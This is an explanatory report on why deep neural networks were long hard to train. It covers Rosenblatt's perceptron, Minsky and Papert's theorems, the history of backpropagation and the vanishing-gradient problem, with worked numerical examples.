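# How the difficulty of training neural networks held back AI, and what its solution did to expectations of progress

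## What does training a neural network involve, and what can go wrong?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. Its builders choose the function's general form, then use a procedure called training to set the thousands or billions of numbers in it from examples. Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, but for about half a century they could not reliably train networks with many layers. They overcame this difficulty in stages between 1986 and 2015, and the same family of methods now produces the strongest AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots. People who argue about how fast AI will improve, or whether a comparable obstacle lies ahead, often draw on this history. Their arguments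 depend on what the difficulty was, which takes a little arithmetic to explain.

### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is made of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then adds a bias, another adjustable number, which shifts the total up or down, and passes the total through a fixed curve, called the activation function, to produce its output. A weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. A weight near zero gives an input hardly any influence, and a negative weight means that a larger input lowers the total.

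Early trainable networks used an all-or-nothing activation function that output 1 if the total exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains that this makes gradual training awkward because a tiny change in a weight can flip a unit from 0 to 1, which may upset the network's answers on every other example. A smooth curve avoids the problem because a small change in a weight causes only a small change in the output. The usual choice for decades was the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total. It gives 0.5 when z is 0, approaches 1 when z is large and approaches 0 when z is very negative.

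A neural network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. A deep network has several hidden layers. The activation function has to be nonlinear because, as Boston University's lecture notes *Neural Networks I* point out, a stack of layers with linear activations collapses into a single linear transformation. Hidden layers also make training harder, because each training example includes the correct output but not the correct values for the hidden units. The training procedure has to work out what those units should represent, as *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explains.

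### One training step, with numbers

Take a single sigmoid unit with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Its weights are currently w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.3, its bias is b = −0.2, and the correct output for this example, the target t, is 1. The total is

z = (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) − 0.2 = 0.8

and the output is

y = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.690.

The unit falls short of its target by 0.310. Training needs a single number for how bad that is, and the three researchers used half the squared difference, both in that paper and in a longer chapter of the same year, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*:

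E = ½(y − t)² ≈ 0.0481.

The next step is to ask, for each weight, how much this error would change if the weight rose slightly. One could simply try it. Raising w₁ from 0.40 to 0.41 and redoing the sum lowers the error by about 0.00066, which is a rate of −0.066 per unit of weight. That rate is the gradient for w₁. Calculus gives the same figure without any trial, as a product of three factors:

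gradient for w₁ = (y − t) × y(1 − y) × x₁ ≈ (−0.310) × 0.214 × 1 ≈ −0.066.

The factor (y − t) is how fast the error changes with the output, y(1 − y) is the slope of the sigmoid at the current output, and x₁ is how fast the total changes with the weight. For w₂ the last factor is 2, so its gradient is −0.133. The bias behaves like a weight whose input is always 1, so its gradient is −0.066.

All three gradients are negative, which means that raising any of these numbers would lower the error. Gradient descent moves each of them a short way in the direction that lowers it:

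new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient).

With a learning rate of 1, w₁ becomes 0.466, w₂ becomes 0.433 and b becomes −0.134. The same inputs now give an output of 0.768 and an error of 0.0269, about 44 percent lower than before. The second weight moved twice as far as the first because its input was twice as large, so it had more effect on the output. Researchers call this way of dividing responsibility for the error "credit assignment". It is trivial for one unit but hard for a weight several layers deep.

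Real training repeats the step many times over many examples. The learning rate must be chosen carefully. Boston University's notes illustrate this with the error curve 3w² − 4w + 5, which has a single weight, w, and is lowest at w = 2/3. Each step multiplies the distance to that point by (1 − 6 × learning rate). At a rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the distance to 40 percent of what it was. At 0.4, each step overshoots the lowest point and ends up 40 percent farther from it than before, so the error grows without limit.

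### Representation, training and generalization

Histories of neural networks often fail to separate three questions: whether some setting of the network's weights would do the job, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the trained network gives good answers on new data. A network can succeed on any one of these and fail on another. Jeremy Bernstein, lecturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called them approximation, optimization and generalization, and described them as pieces of one puzzle.

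Representation is the easiest to show by hand. The exclusive-or function gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and no network without a hidden layer can compute it from those two inputs. In their 1986 chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues drew a network that can, using one hidden unit that switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's output, and switches on if the result exceeds 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0 give 1, so it switches on; inputs of 1 and 1 give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. The network's designers chose its weights themselves instead of training it.

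Mathematicians have proved a far more general version. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), surveys classical theorems establishing that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough units and a suitable activation function. The theorems do not give the number of units, which may be absurdly large. Bernstein showed his students a simple construction in which it grows roughly as (L/ε)^d, where L is the steepest slope of the target function, ε the tolerated error and d the number of inputs. If L/ε is 10, two inputs require about a hundred units and ten inputs about ten billion. He expected problems with more structure to need far fewer, and did not present the result as important. Such proofs also leave out training. In the approximation results that *Approximation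 and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* (2024) reviews, the weights are "hand-picked and not trained", much as in the exclusive-or network.

Whether training finds a solution has to be tested by experiment. In their *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to judge whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical about its middle. Starting from small random weights, gradient descent found a neat solution after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. Because the training data contained every possible row, this result could not show whether the network would generalize to new cases. Another experiment in the paper tested generalization. The researchers encoded two family trees as 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer" and trained a five-layer network on 100 of them. It correctly completed the four facts left out of training,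 though four cases make a very small test.

A network can fit its training data and still fail on new inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new pictures, since there was nothing to learn. The networks, their size and the training method were the same as with the true labels, so neither the ability to represent an answer nor success in training guarantees generalization. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have memorized the same random labels still differ substantially from one another on unseen inputs. The training examples therefore leave much of a network's behavior on new inputs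 undetermined, and how networks trained on real data come to generalize well remains a puzzle.

Jiao and colleagues give the formal version of the split. The quantity of interest is how far a trained network's expected error on new data exceeds that of the best possible predictor. This excess is at most the sum of three terms:

approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error.

Approximation error is the error that even the best network of the chosen form would make. Statistical error is the largest gap, across all networks of that form, between performance on the training sample and performance in general. Optimization error is how much worse the trained network fits the sample than the best-fitting network of that form would.

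### The ways training fails

A neural network can fail to work for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The most basic is the lack of a rule for changing the hidden weights. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that earlier research had produced a simple, guaranteed rule for networks without hidden units, but no equally powerful rule for networks with them.

Even with a rule, the error signal that reaches a weight may be too weak to use. The sigmoid's slope, y(1 − y), is at most 0.25 and almost vanishes when the output is near 0 or 1. Suppose the total in the example above were 6 and the target 0. The output would be 0.998, about as wrong as it could be, and the error would be ten times larger than before, but the gradient for the bias would be about 27 times smaller. In a deep network, such factors multiply from layer to layer, so the signal can fade towards zero or, where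 the weights are large, explode.

Training can also stop or slow down before it reaches the lowest possible error. In a network with linear activations and no hidden units, the squared error forms a bowl with a single lowest point. With hidden units, the error surface is no longer a simple bowl. Gradient descent may then settle in a local minimum, which is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest point overall, or linger near a saddle point, where the surface is level but falls away in some directions. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, lists both among the most vexing difficulties of training, alongside vanishing gradients. In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not guarantee the best solution, but they very rarely saw it get stuck in a poor local minimum, and then only in networks with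 barely enough connections for the task.

The remaining two failures come from shortages. Without enough computing power, a sound method may not finish in a reasonable time. A large network trained on too little data fits its examples but fails on new ones, which researchers call overfitting. O'Reilly's *Training Deep Neural Nets* treats slow training and overfitting as problems separate from fading gradients, each with its own remedies.

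Comparing a network's error on its training examples with its error on new ones considerably narrows down what went wrong. If the error is high even on the training examples, more examples will probably not help, and the fault lies in the network's form, the training rule, the error signal, the stopping point or the computing time. If the error is low on the training examples but high on new ones, the problem is more likely too little data. Reports that a network "did not work" often omit this comparison, which makes old failures hard to interpret.

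### Dates for orientation

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, describes the perceptron, an early trainable network. |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, in which they prove limits on networks without trainable hidden layers. |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularize backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every weight in one backward pass. |
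| 1991 | Sepp Hochreiter, in his diploma thesis, analyses why the error signal fades or explodes. |
| 2006 | Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduce layer-wise pre-training: they train a deep network one layer at a time before training it as a whole. |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a deep network for recognizing images, wins the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. |
| 2015 | Kaiming He and colleagues train networks of more than a hundred layers with residual connections, paths that let signals bypass a layer. |
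| 2020 | Researchers at OpenAI publish scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, data and training compute. |

Not every method in the table lasted. Researchers relied on layer-wise pre-training for several years and then, according to O'Reilly's *Beyond Gradient Descent*, switched to training whole networks directly once optimization methods had improved.

### Blocking problems

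In this report, a *blocking problem* is an unsolved problem that holds up a whole line of work, however much effort goes into the other parts. The term is not established. Many hard problems are not blocking, because each extra year of work or faster machine brings a little progress. With a blocking problem, results should stay roughly the same as effort and resources grow, then improve once one particular thing changes.

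Each part of that pattern needs checking, starting with whether effort grew. American and British agencies reduced their funding for neural networks after 1969, so slow progress in the 1970s is weak evidence of an obstacle, because fewer people were looking for a way past it. Flat results can also mislead. A network may be useless below a certain size, in which case a shortage of computing power looks like a blocking problem until computers are powerful enough.

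The hardest part is showing that one change made the difference, because in practice several things change together. Good evidence comes from experiments that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed, as the random-label experiment did for generalization. For example, a laboratory might find that its ten-layer network's training error stays high with four times the computing time, and again with ten times the data. If the researchers then change only the range from which they draw the starting weights, and the error falls, they have good grounds for saying that the starting weights were the obstacle, at least for that network and task. If the extra computing time alone had steadily lowered the error, the problem would have been a shortage of computing time.

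There can also be several obstacles in sequence, so that removing a real one brings only a modest gain before the next one limits progress. This makes the idea easy to abuse, since a believer can blame almost any disappointment on another hidden obstacle. Theory offers limited protection against this. Jiao and colleagues present guarantees for all three kinds of error at once, but these depend on specially structured networks and a matching training procedure. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) describe the dominant method in AI today as largely trial and error in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. A claim about a blocking problem is therefore most useful when its author names the obstacle beforehand and says which change should remove it.

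## Why could nobody train networks with hidden layers before the 1980s?

Researchers in the early 1960s knew that they lacked a dependable rule for training the weights that lead into hidden units. The calculus behind such a rule was almost three centuries old, and several people applied it to closely related problems between 1960 and 1974, but most neural network researchers did not learn of the method until 1986.

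### Rosenblatt's rule and its guarantee

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a perceptron in hardware, the Mark I. Newspapers predicted that such machines would soon see and even reproduce. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a "retina" of 400 input units connected to 512 association units, which were connected to eight output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 points of the retina, through connections that never changed. Training altered only the weights between the association units and the outputs, so the machine had a middle layer but could not train it.

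The output units were all-or-nothing. After each example, Rosenblatt's rule changed their weights as follows, with t for the target and y for the output:

new weight = old weight + (t − y) × input.

The bias counts as a weight whose input is always 1. If the answer is right, t − y is zero and the weights don't change. The rule adds the inputs to the weights when the unit should have switched on but did not, and subtracts them when it switched on wrongly. For example, the rule can learn the "and" function, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If every weight starts at zero and each sweep covers the four cases in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the rule makes ten corrections in five sweeps. It ends with weights of 2 and 1 and a bias of −2, which answer all four cases correctly.

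Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees this kind of success whenever success is possible. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the rule finds such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The proof is short. Treat each list of weights or inputs as an arrow in space. Suppose an arrow of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ, and no input arrow is longer than R. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of that solution, so k corrections carry them at least kγ that way. Corrections happen only after mistakes, however, and a correction after a mistake cannot add more than R² to the squared length of the weights. Their length is therefore at most R√k. No arrow reaches farther in any direction than its own length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives

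k ≤ (R/γ)².

The guarantee covers training, not representation. If no setting of the weights is correct, the rule keeps making corrections forever.

### What a single unit cannot compute

The exclusive-or function is the smallest case in which no setting is correct. A single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would have to satisfy four conditions:

- for inputs 0 and 0, b ≤ 0;
- for inputs 1 and 0, w₁ + b > 0;
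- for inputs 0 and 1, w₂ + b > 0;
- for inputs 1 and 1, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both hold, so no such unit exists.

A single hidden unit removes the difficulty, as the hand-built network in the previous section shows.

This was already known in 1969. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review by the engineer J. K. Hawkins, who used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins noted that the share of logical functions these networks can compute shrinks toward zero as inputs are added. A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. Hawkins also wrote that networks with several layers could compute any such function, but that nobody had found general criteria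 for training the intermediate layers.

### Three groups that tried

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had its own rule for training single-layer networks, called least mean squares, and tried hard to train a second layer. When the network gave a wrong answer, their procedure first changed whichever hidden units needed the smallest adjustment. It changed the output layer only if no such adjustment worked. Widrow reported in 1962 that this succeeded in a network with three hidden units and one output, but he could not turn it into a general rule. His group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", he told Olazaran in an interview. By the mid-1960s he had moved to adaptive filters, where least mean squares worked very well. It was later used in modems and echo cancellers for telephone lines.

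Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same trouble with a machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure was known for adjusting both layers together. The project ran out of money around that time, and the group turned to robotics and to symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

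In 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers efficiently. He hoped for a theoretical answer, but he thought other problems on the list were harder, especially separating a figure from its background. He described most of the rest, including the training of earlier layers, as "mopping-up" operations. So even the field's leading figure seems to have underestimated the problem.

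These failures are fairly good evidence of a blocking problem, because three capable groups with different machines got stuck at the same point, and money alone would not obviously have helped them. Widrow and Rosen gave their accounts in 1989, when they could already see from backpropagation what they had missed, but Hawkins, Rosenblatt and Nilsson described the gap in print at the time.

### Thresholds and the assignment of credit

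Much of the difficulty came from the all-or-nothing unit, which researchers had inherited from a 1943 model of the nerve cell. Suppose a hidden unit has a threshold of 0 and its weighted inputs total 0.8, so it outputs 1. Raising one of its weights slightly might move the total to 0.81, but the output would still be 1 and the network's error would not change. The gradient for that weight is therefore zero, as it is for any total other than the threshold. At the threshold, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined, so gradient descent cannot be used to adjust the weight in either case.

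The single-layer rules worked around the threshold's lack of a useful slope. Rosenblatt's rule uses no slope, only the difference between the output and its target. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff measured the error on the total before the threshold, where it varies smoothly. But both methods need a target for each unit they train, and training examples don't provide targets for hidden units. Removing the thresholds would not have helped, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Gradient descent needed units that were both smooth and nonlinear, such as the sigmoid.

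In a 1961 survey of artificial intelligence, Marvin Minsky named the wider difficulty the credit-assignment problem. A chess program may make a million internal decisions and learn only at the end whether it won or lost, so it needs some way to divide the credit among them. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are nearly independent, and Minsky thought that machines for which this was true could solve only weak problems. He cited a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to learn to write 64-instruction computer programs by rewarding each instruction that appeared in a successful one. It took about a thousand times longer than random guessing would have. Minsky had the impression that people working on random neural nets did not appreciate how urgent the problem was.

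Minsky's own remedy was to break tasks into subgoals and to train machines on carefully graded sequences of problems. The chain rule of calculus offers a more direct method for a network of smooth units, since it gives each weight's effect on the error exactly. But it solves only part of the problem Minsky described, because a chess program makes separate choices over time and the rules of chess cannot be differentiated.

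### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent several years turning their doubts about perceptrons into theorems. The machines in their 1969 book had one trainable layer, fed by association units that each received input from only part of the retina. They called the largest number of points feeding into any one unit the *order* of the perceptron. They wanted to know whether weighting and adding up many local observations was enough to answer a question about the whole picture.

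Parity, or whether the number of active points is odd or even, is such a question, and exclusive-or is parity for two points. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity on a retina of N points. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are active, so averaging the weights over every possible rearrangement gives a perceptron that still computes parity. Its total depends only on the number of active points, n, and is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. To give the right answers, the total must switch sides of the threshold each time n increases by 1, from 0 to N. That makes N crossings, and a polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times. So k must be at least N, which means that at least one association unit must be connected to every point on the retina.

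They also considered connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Their simplest argument applies to a machine whose association units each take input from only a small disc of the retina. It uses four long figures that differ only at the two ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both ends produces a figure in two pieces again. No disc is wide enough to cover both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the machine's total add. If each change alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together must do so too, and the machine wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. The contradiction is the same as in exclusive-or. They pointed out that ordinary serial programs compute both properties easily.

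The theorems are correct, but Rosenblatt's side disputed their importance. His colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception need not do so either. He added that a perceptron enthusiast would be more interested in machines with several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics but "pretty much irrelevant", because his group had already moved on to more complicated networks. His group had been unable to train those networks, however.

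Minsky and Papert proved almost nothing about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem. In a 1971 report to funding agencies, they conceded that virtually nothing was known about what one class of machines with hidden layers could compute, but said they believed these machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

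### Did the book end the funding?

In the familiar account, *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, when he told an interviewer that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that "our book put a stop to those".

Neural network research was already in decline when Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons came out in 1969. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had left the field by about 1966. Marvin Denicoff, who handled grants at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Denicoff's office could offer some $40,000 or $50,000, whereas the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency gave hundreds of thousands or millions, and it had chosen symbolic AI. American science budgets were also growing more slowly from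 about 1965, and an amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military research to have a direct military use. A Cornell official blamed that amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Much of the damage from the quarrel over perceptrons came before Minsky and Papert's book, but that does not entirely clear them of blame for the decline. Minsky had been arguing publicly against perceptrons since the late 1950s, and researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that his arguments had an effect by the mid-1960s.

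In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) examined how people came to remember *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had to be abandoned. He attributed this "official" reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which gained legitimacy from the absence of a credible rival. Papert (1988) also objected to the standard history, comparing it to a fairytale in which he had been given a part. He said that more than half of the book reported things perceptrons could do, and that researchers fond of universal judgements had turned it into a proof that neural nets were bad in general. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout those years, instead remembered the "political hostility" of Minsky and Papert.

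The sociological account explains well why a guess came to be taken for a theorem, but I think it explains less well why nobody had a training rule. Olazaran holds that neither side's arguments were intrinsically more compelling than the other's, yet his own interviews describe people who left because their multilayer networks would not train. More money and goodwill might have kept enough of them at work to find a rule sooner, but they might also have run into the limits of the hardware. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong, argued that neural networks twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable area of silicon.

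### The method in other hands

The missing mathematics was already in use outside the main American groups. To plan controls such as a rocket's path, the engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson worked out around 1960 how to pass derivatives backwards through a sequence of steps. In 1967 Shun'ichi Amari in Japan published a way to train multilayer networks by gradient descent. By his account, his student Saito used it in a computer experiment, where a five-layer network with two trainable layers learned to separate classes that no single-layer network could.

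Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, written in Finland, contains the general algorithm, which takes a calculation made up of many small steps and computes the derivative of the result with respect to every input in one backward pass. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in long computations and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the method independently in the early 1970s, included it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and applied it to neural networks in a 1982 publication.

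Little came of this work, most likely for ordinary reasons. The control engineers and Linnainmaa were solving other problems and published for other readers. Amari did address neural networks, but he had little computing power to show what the method could do. By the time Werbos finished his thesis, the American groups that had most needed his answer had broken up, and their successors in AI thought the question was settled.

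### Backpropagation with numbers

Backpropagation extends the single-unit calculation from the previous section to hidden layers. For example, a network of sigmoid units is being trained on exclusive-or. Both inputs are 1, so the target is 0. Hidden unit A has weights 0.6 and 0.4, and hidden unit B has weights 0.3 and −0.3. The output unit has a weight of 1 for A and −0.5 for B. All the biases are 0.

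The forward pass computes the answer:

- A has a total of 1.0 and an output of 0.731.
- B has a total of 0 and an output of 0.5.
- The output unit has a total of 0.731 − 0.25 = 0.481, so y = 0.618.
- The error is E = ½(0.618 − 0)² ≈ 0.191.

The backward pass gives every unit an error signal, δ, defined as the rate at which the error changes with that unit's total. For the output unit this is the familiar product

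δ(output) = (y − t) × y(1 − y) = 0.618 × 0.236 ≈ 0.146.

A weight's gradient is the δ of the unit it leads into multiplied by the signal it carries. The gradient is therefore 0.146 × 0.731 ≈ 0.107 for the weight from A and 0.146 × 0.5 ≈ 0.073 for the weight from B.

A hidden unit has no target, but it affects the error only through the output unit. Its δ is therefore the output unit's δ, multiplied by the weight that connects them and by the hidden unit's own slope:

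δ(A) = 0.146 × 1 × 0.731(1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.0287

δ(B) = 0.146 × (−0.5) × 0.5(1 − 0.5) ≈ −0.0182.

Both inputs are 1, so these figures are also the gradients for the weights and biases of A and B. The signs make sense because the output is too high, and A raises it while B lowers it, so A should become less active and B more active. As a check, raising A's first weight from 0.60 to 0.61 and recomputing the whole network gives an error about 0.00029 higher, which is the same rate of 0.029. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 lowers the output from 0.618 to 0.549 and cuts the error by 21 percent.

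If a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, its δ is its own slope multiplied by the sum of those units' δ values, each weighted by its connection to the hidden unit. Applying this rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for every weight in a network of any depth.

The alternative to backpropagation is to nudge each weight in turn and measure how the error changes. This needs one forward pass per weight, plus one with the weights unchanged for comparison. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs two multiplications per weight instead of one, the first to compute the weight's gradient and the second to pass the error signal back. A training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, whatever the size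 of the network. If a forward pass through a network with a million weights took one second, a single training step would take more than eleven days by nudging and about three seconds by backpropagation.

The network above has only nine adjustable numbers, so nudging each in turn would take just ten forward passes per training step. Anyone in the 1960s with smooth units and access to a computer could have trained it that way. For problems this small, researchers needed to give up the threshold and treat training as descent on an error surface, but they did not need the speed of backpropagation. That speed became indispensable as networks grew.

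### What changed in 1986, and who deserves the credit

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed people who wanted to build learning networks that the method supplied the missing training rule, and what it could produce. In the longer of their two 1986 publications, they trained networks on exclusive-or and parity, the problems that had come to represent the failure of perceptrons. Their parity network was consistent with the 1969 theorem because they dropped the restriction to local observations. Each hidden unit saw all the inputs, as the theorem requires.

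The hidden units of the family-tree network in their *Nature* paper came to represent features such as a person's generation and branch of the family. Credit assignment had produced these useful intermediate concepts without a programmer defining them or encoding them in the input.

The three concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning was misplaced. But they had no equivalent of Rosenblatt's theorem, and their evidence came from small, artificial tasks. In an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert replied that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected gradient descent to fail on large problems because of local minima, enormous weights and slow convergence.

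Researchers have argued ever since over who invented backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent neural network researcher, has long complained that the field gives the 1986 group credit that belongs to Linnainmaa, Amari, Werbos and others. He is right about the dates, since Linnainmaa published the general algorithm sixteen years earlier and Werbos had applied it to neural networks by 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun also developed their own versions around 1985. Hinton has acknowledged that people in other fields invented the method before his group did. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams can still fairly claim to have demonstrated that hidden units trained in this way learn useful representations, and their work persuaded large numbers of researchers to try the method.

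## Why did backpropagation not settle the matter?

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient, but after 1986 researchers discovered that this gradient can still be of little use. Networks with one or two hidden layers usually learned, but deeper ones learned slowly, badly or not at all. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber (2014) dates the discovery of this problem in practice to the late 1980s and research into its causes to the early 1990s.

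### One factor per layer

The trouble follows from the backward pass described in the previous section. In a chain with one unit per layer, each step back towards the input multiplies the error signal, δ, by one more weight and one more slope:

δ(k layers back) = δ(output) × (w₁ × s₁) × (w₂ × s₂) × … × (w_k × s_k),

where each w is a weight on the way back and each s is the slope of the unit it leads to.

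A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so passing the gradient back through ten layers with weights of 1 multiplies it by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. This problem is called the vanishing gradient, and it makes the weights near the input change about a million times more slowly than those near the output. Raising the learning rate doesn't fix this, because a rate high enough for the first layer would be a million times too high for the last.

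Large weights cause the opposite problem, called the exploding gradient. With weights of 8 and slopes of 0.25, each layer doubles the signal, so ten layers multiply it by 1,024. The safe range between the two problems is narrow, and nothing in gradient descent keeps the network within it. For the signal to stay within a factor of two of its original size, the typical factor per layer must lie between 0.93 and 1.07 for ten layers, and between 0.993 and 1.007 for a hundred.

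Real layers contain many units, so the signal returns along many paths, and paths with opposite signs partly cancel. With random weights of typical size w in layers of n units, each layer multiplies the signal by roughly slope × w × √n. The size of the starting weights therefore matters a great deal, and researchers used this systematically when they devised better initialization methods after 2006.

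Fading gradients were hard to recognize because they rarely stopped learning altogether. The last layers could still learn from whatever the nearly random early layers passed on, so the error fell for a while and then hardly moved. Someone who added layers and saw no benefit could reasonably conclude that the extra layers were useless, especially since one hidden layer is enough in theory.

A slow computer produced much the same symptoms. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces a 2021 interview with Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Norvig heard Hinton talk about neural networks and built one with friends in the laboratory. It learned exclusive-or and then something slightly harder. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and then for another day without converging, so they gave up and returned to knowledge-based systems.

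Norvig believes a modern computer would have finished in about five seconds. If the run lasted 36 hours, that computer would have to be about 26,000 times faster, which is a modest requirement today. But he dates the visit to "1981, I think", five years before the famous backpropagation papers, and does not name the training rule. The students might have needed only more speed, or their method might have been failing in a way that no practical increase in speed would have fixed. They could not have found out which by waiting another day. They would have learned more by comparing the gradients in different layers, since a first-layer gradient thousands of times smaller than the last layer's would have suggested that the method was at fault.

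### Hochreiter's diagnosis

In his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), which Schmidhuber supervised in Munich, Hochreiter worked out what happens to the error signal as it travels back through the network. Computing time was short here too. Some runs took up to a week on shared workstations, so he could not make all the comparisons he wanted.

Hochreiter studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their units' outputs back into the network at the next step. To train such a network with backpropagation, one copies it for every time step and treats the copies as layers with identical weights. A sequence of 100 items thus produces a network about 100 layers deep. Some tasks need all of that depth. In one of his examples, a vehicle takes a wrong turn in a maze, but the mistake becomes apparent only at a dead end much later,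 and the training procedure has to trace the error back to that turn.

In his experiments the sigmoid units' outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, where the average slope is 0.22, and the starting weights had an average size of 0.1. Along a single path, each step back therefore multiplied the error by about 0.022. A network of 16 units has a vast number of paths, but because of the cancellation they raise the factor only about fourfold, to 0.09. Ten steps still shrink the error to less than a billionth of its original size.

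The weights did grow during training, but so slowly that Hochreiter described the result as an extremely long learning time, not an impossibility. He had also encountered exploding gradients. When he held some weights fixed, others often grew until the numbers overflowed the computer's range, and a smaller learning rate only delayed the overflow. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) later recommended a simple remedy for exploding gradients, which is to scale the whole gradient down to a chosen limit whenever it exceeds that limit, keeping its direction. Scaling up a vanishing gradient does not work, because it also scales up the much larger contributions from recent steps.

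Hochreiter explored two solutions. One, which he developed with Schmidhuber, was to shorten the sequence. A first network learns to predict the next item, and a second receives only the items that the first failed to predict. This helps only if the sequence contains regularities. The other solution was to keep the error constant by making each factor, weight times slope, exactly 1. With a fixed weight, this requires a constant slope, so the activation function must be a straight line. The simplest case is a linear unit that feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 1.

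### Storing a bit and learning to store it

Hochreiter noticed that a unit that passes errors back unchanged is poor at holding a stable value. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved a theorem about this conflict. They wanted a network that could store information for any length of time, resist irrelevant inputs, and learn to do both in a reasonable time.

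Their smallest test used one recurrent unit. Its output follows the tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and feeds back into the unit with weight w. When w is greater than 1, the unit has two resting values, one positive and one negative, and can store one bit by settling at either. At w = 1.25, the starting weight in one of their experiments, the resting values are about 0.71 and −0.71. A small disturbance around either shrinks by a factor of

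w × (1 − 0.71²) ≈ 0.62

at each step. This is how the unit resists noise. But 0.62 is also the factor by which an error signal shrinks as it passes back through the same step. After 20 steps about 0.00007 of it remains. Raising w to 2 makes the memory firmer, with a factor of 0.17, and leaves the error signal some eleven orders of magnitude smaller still.

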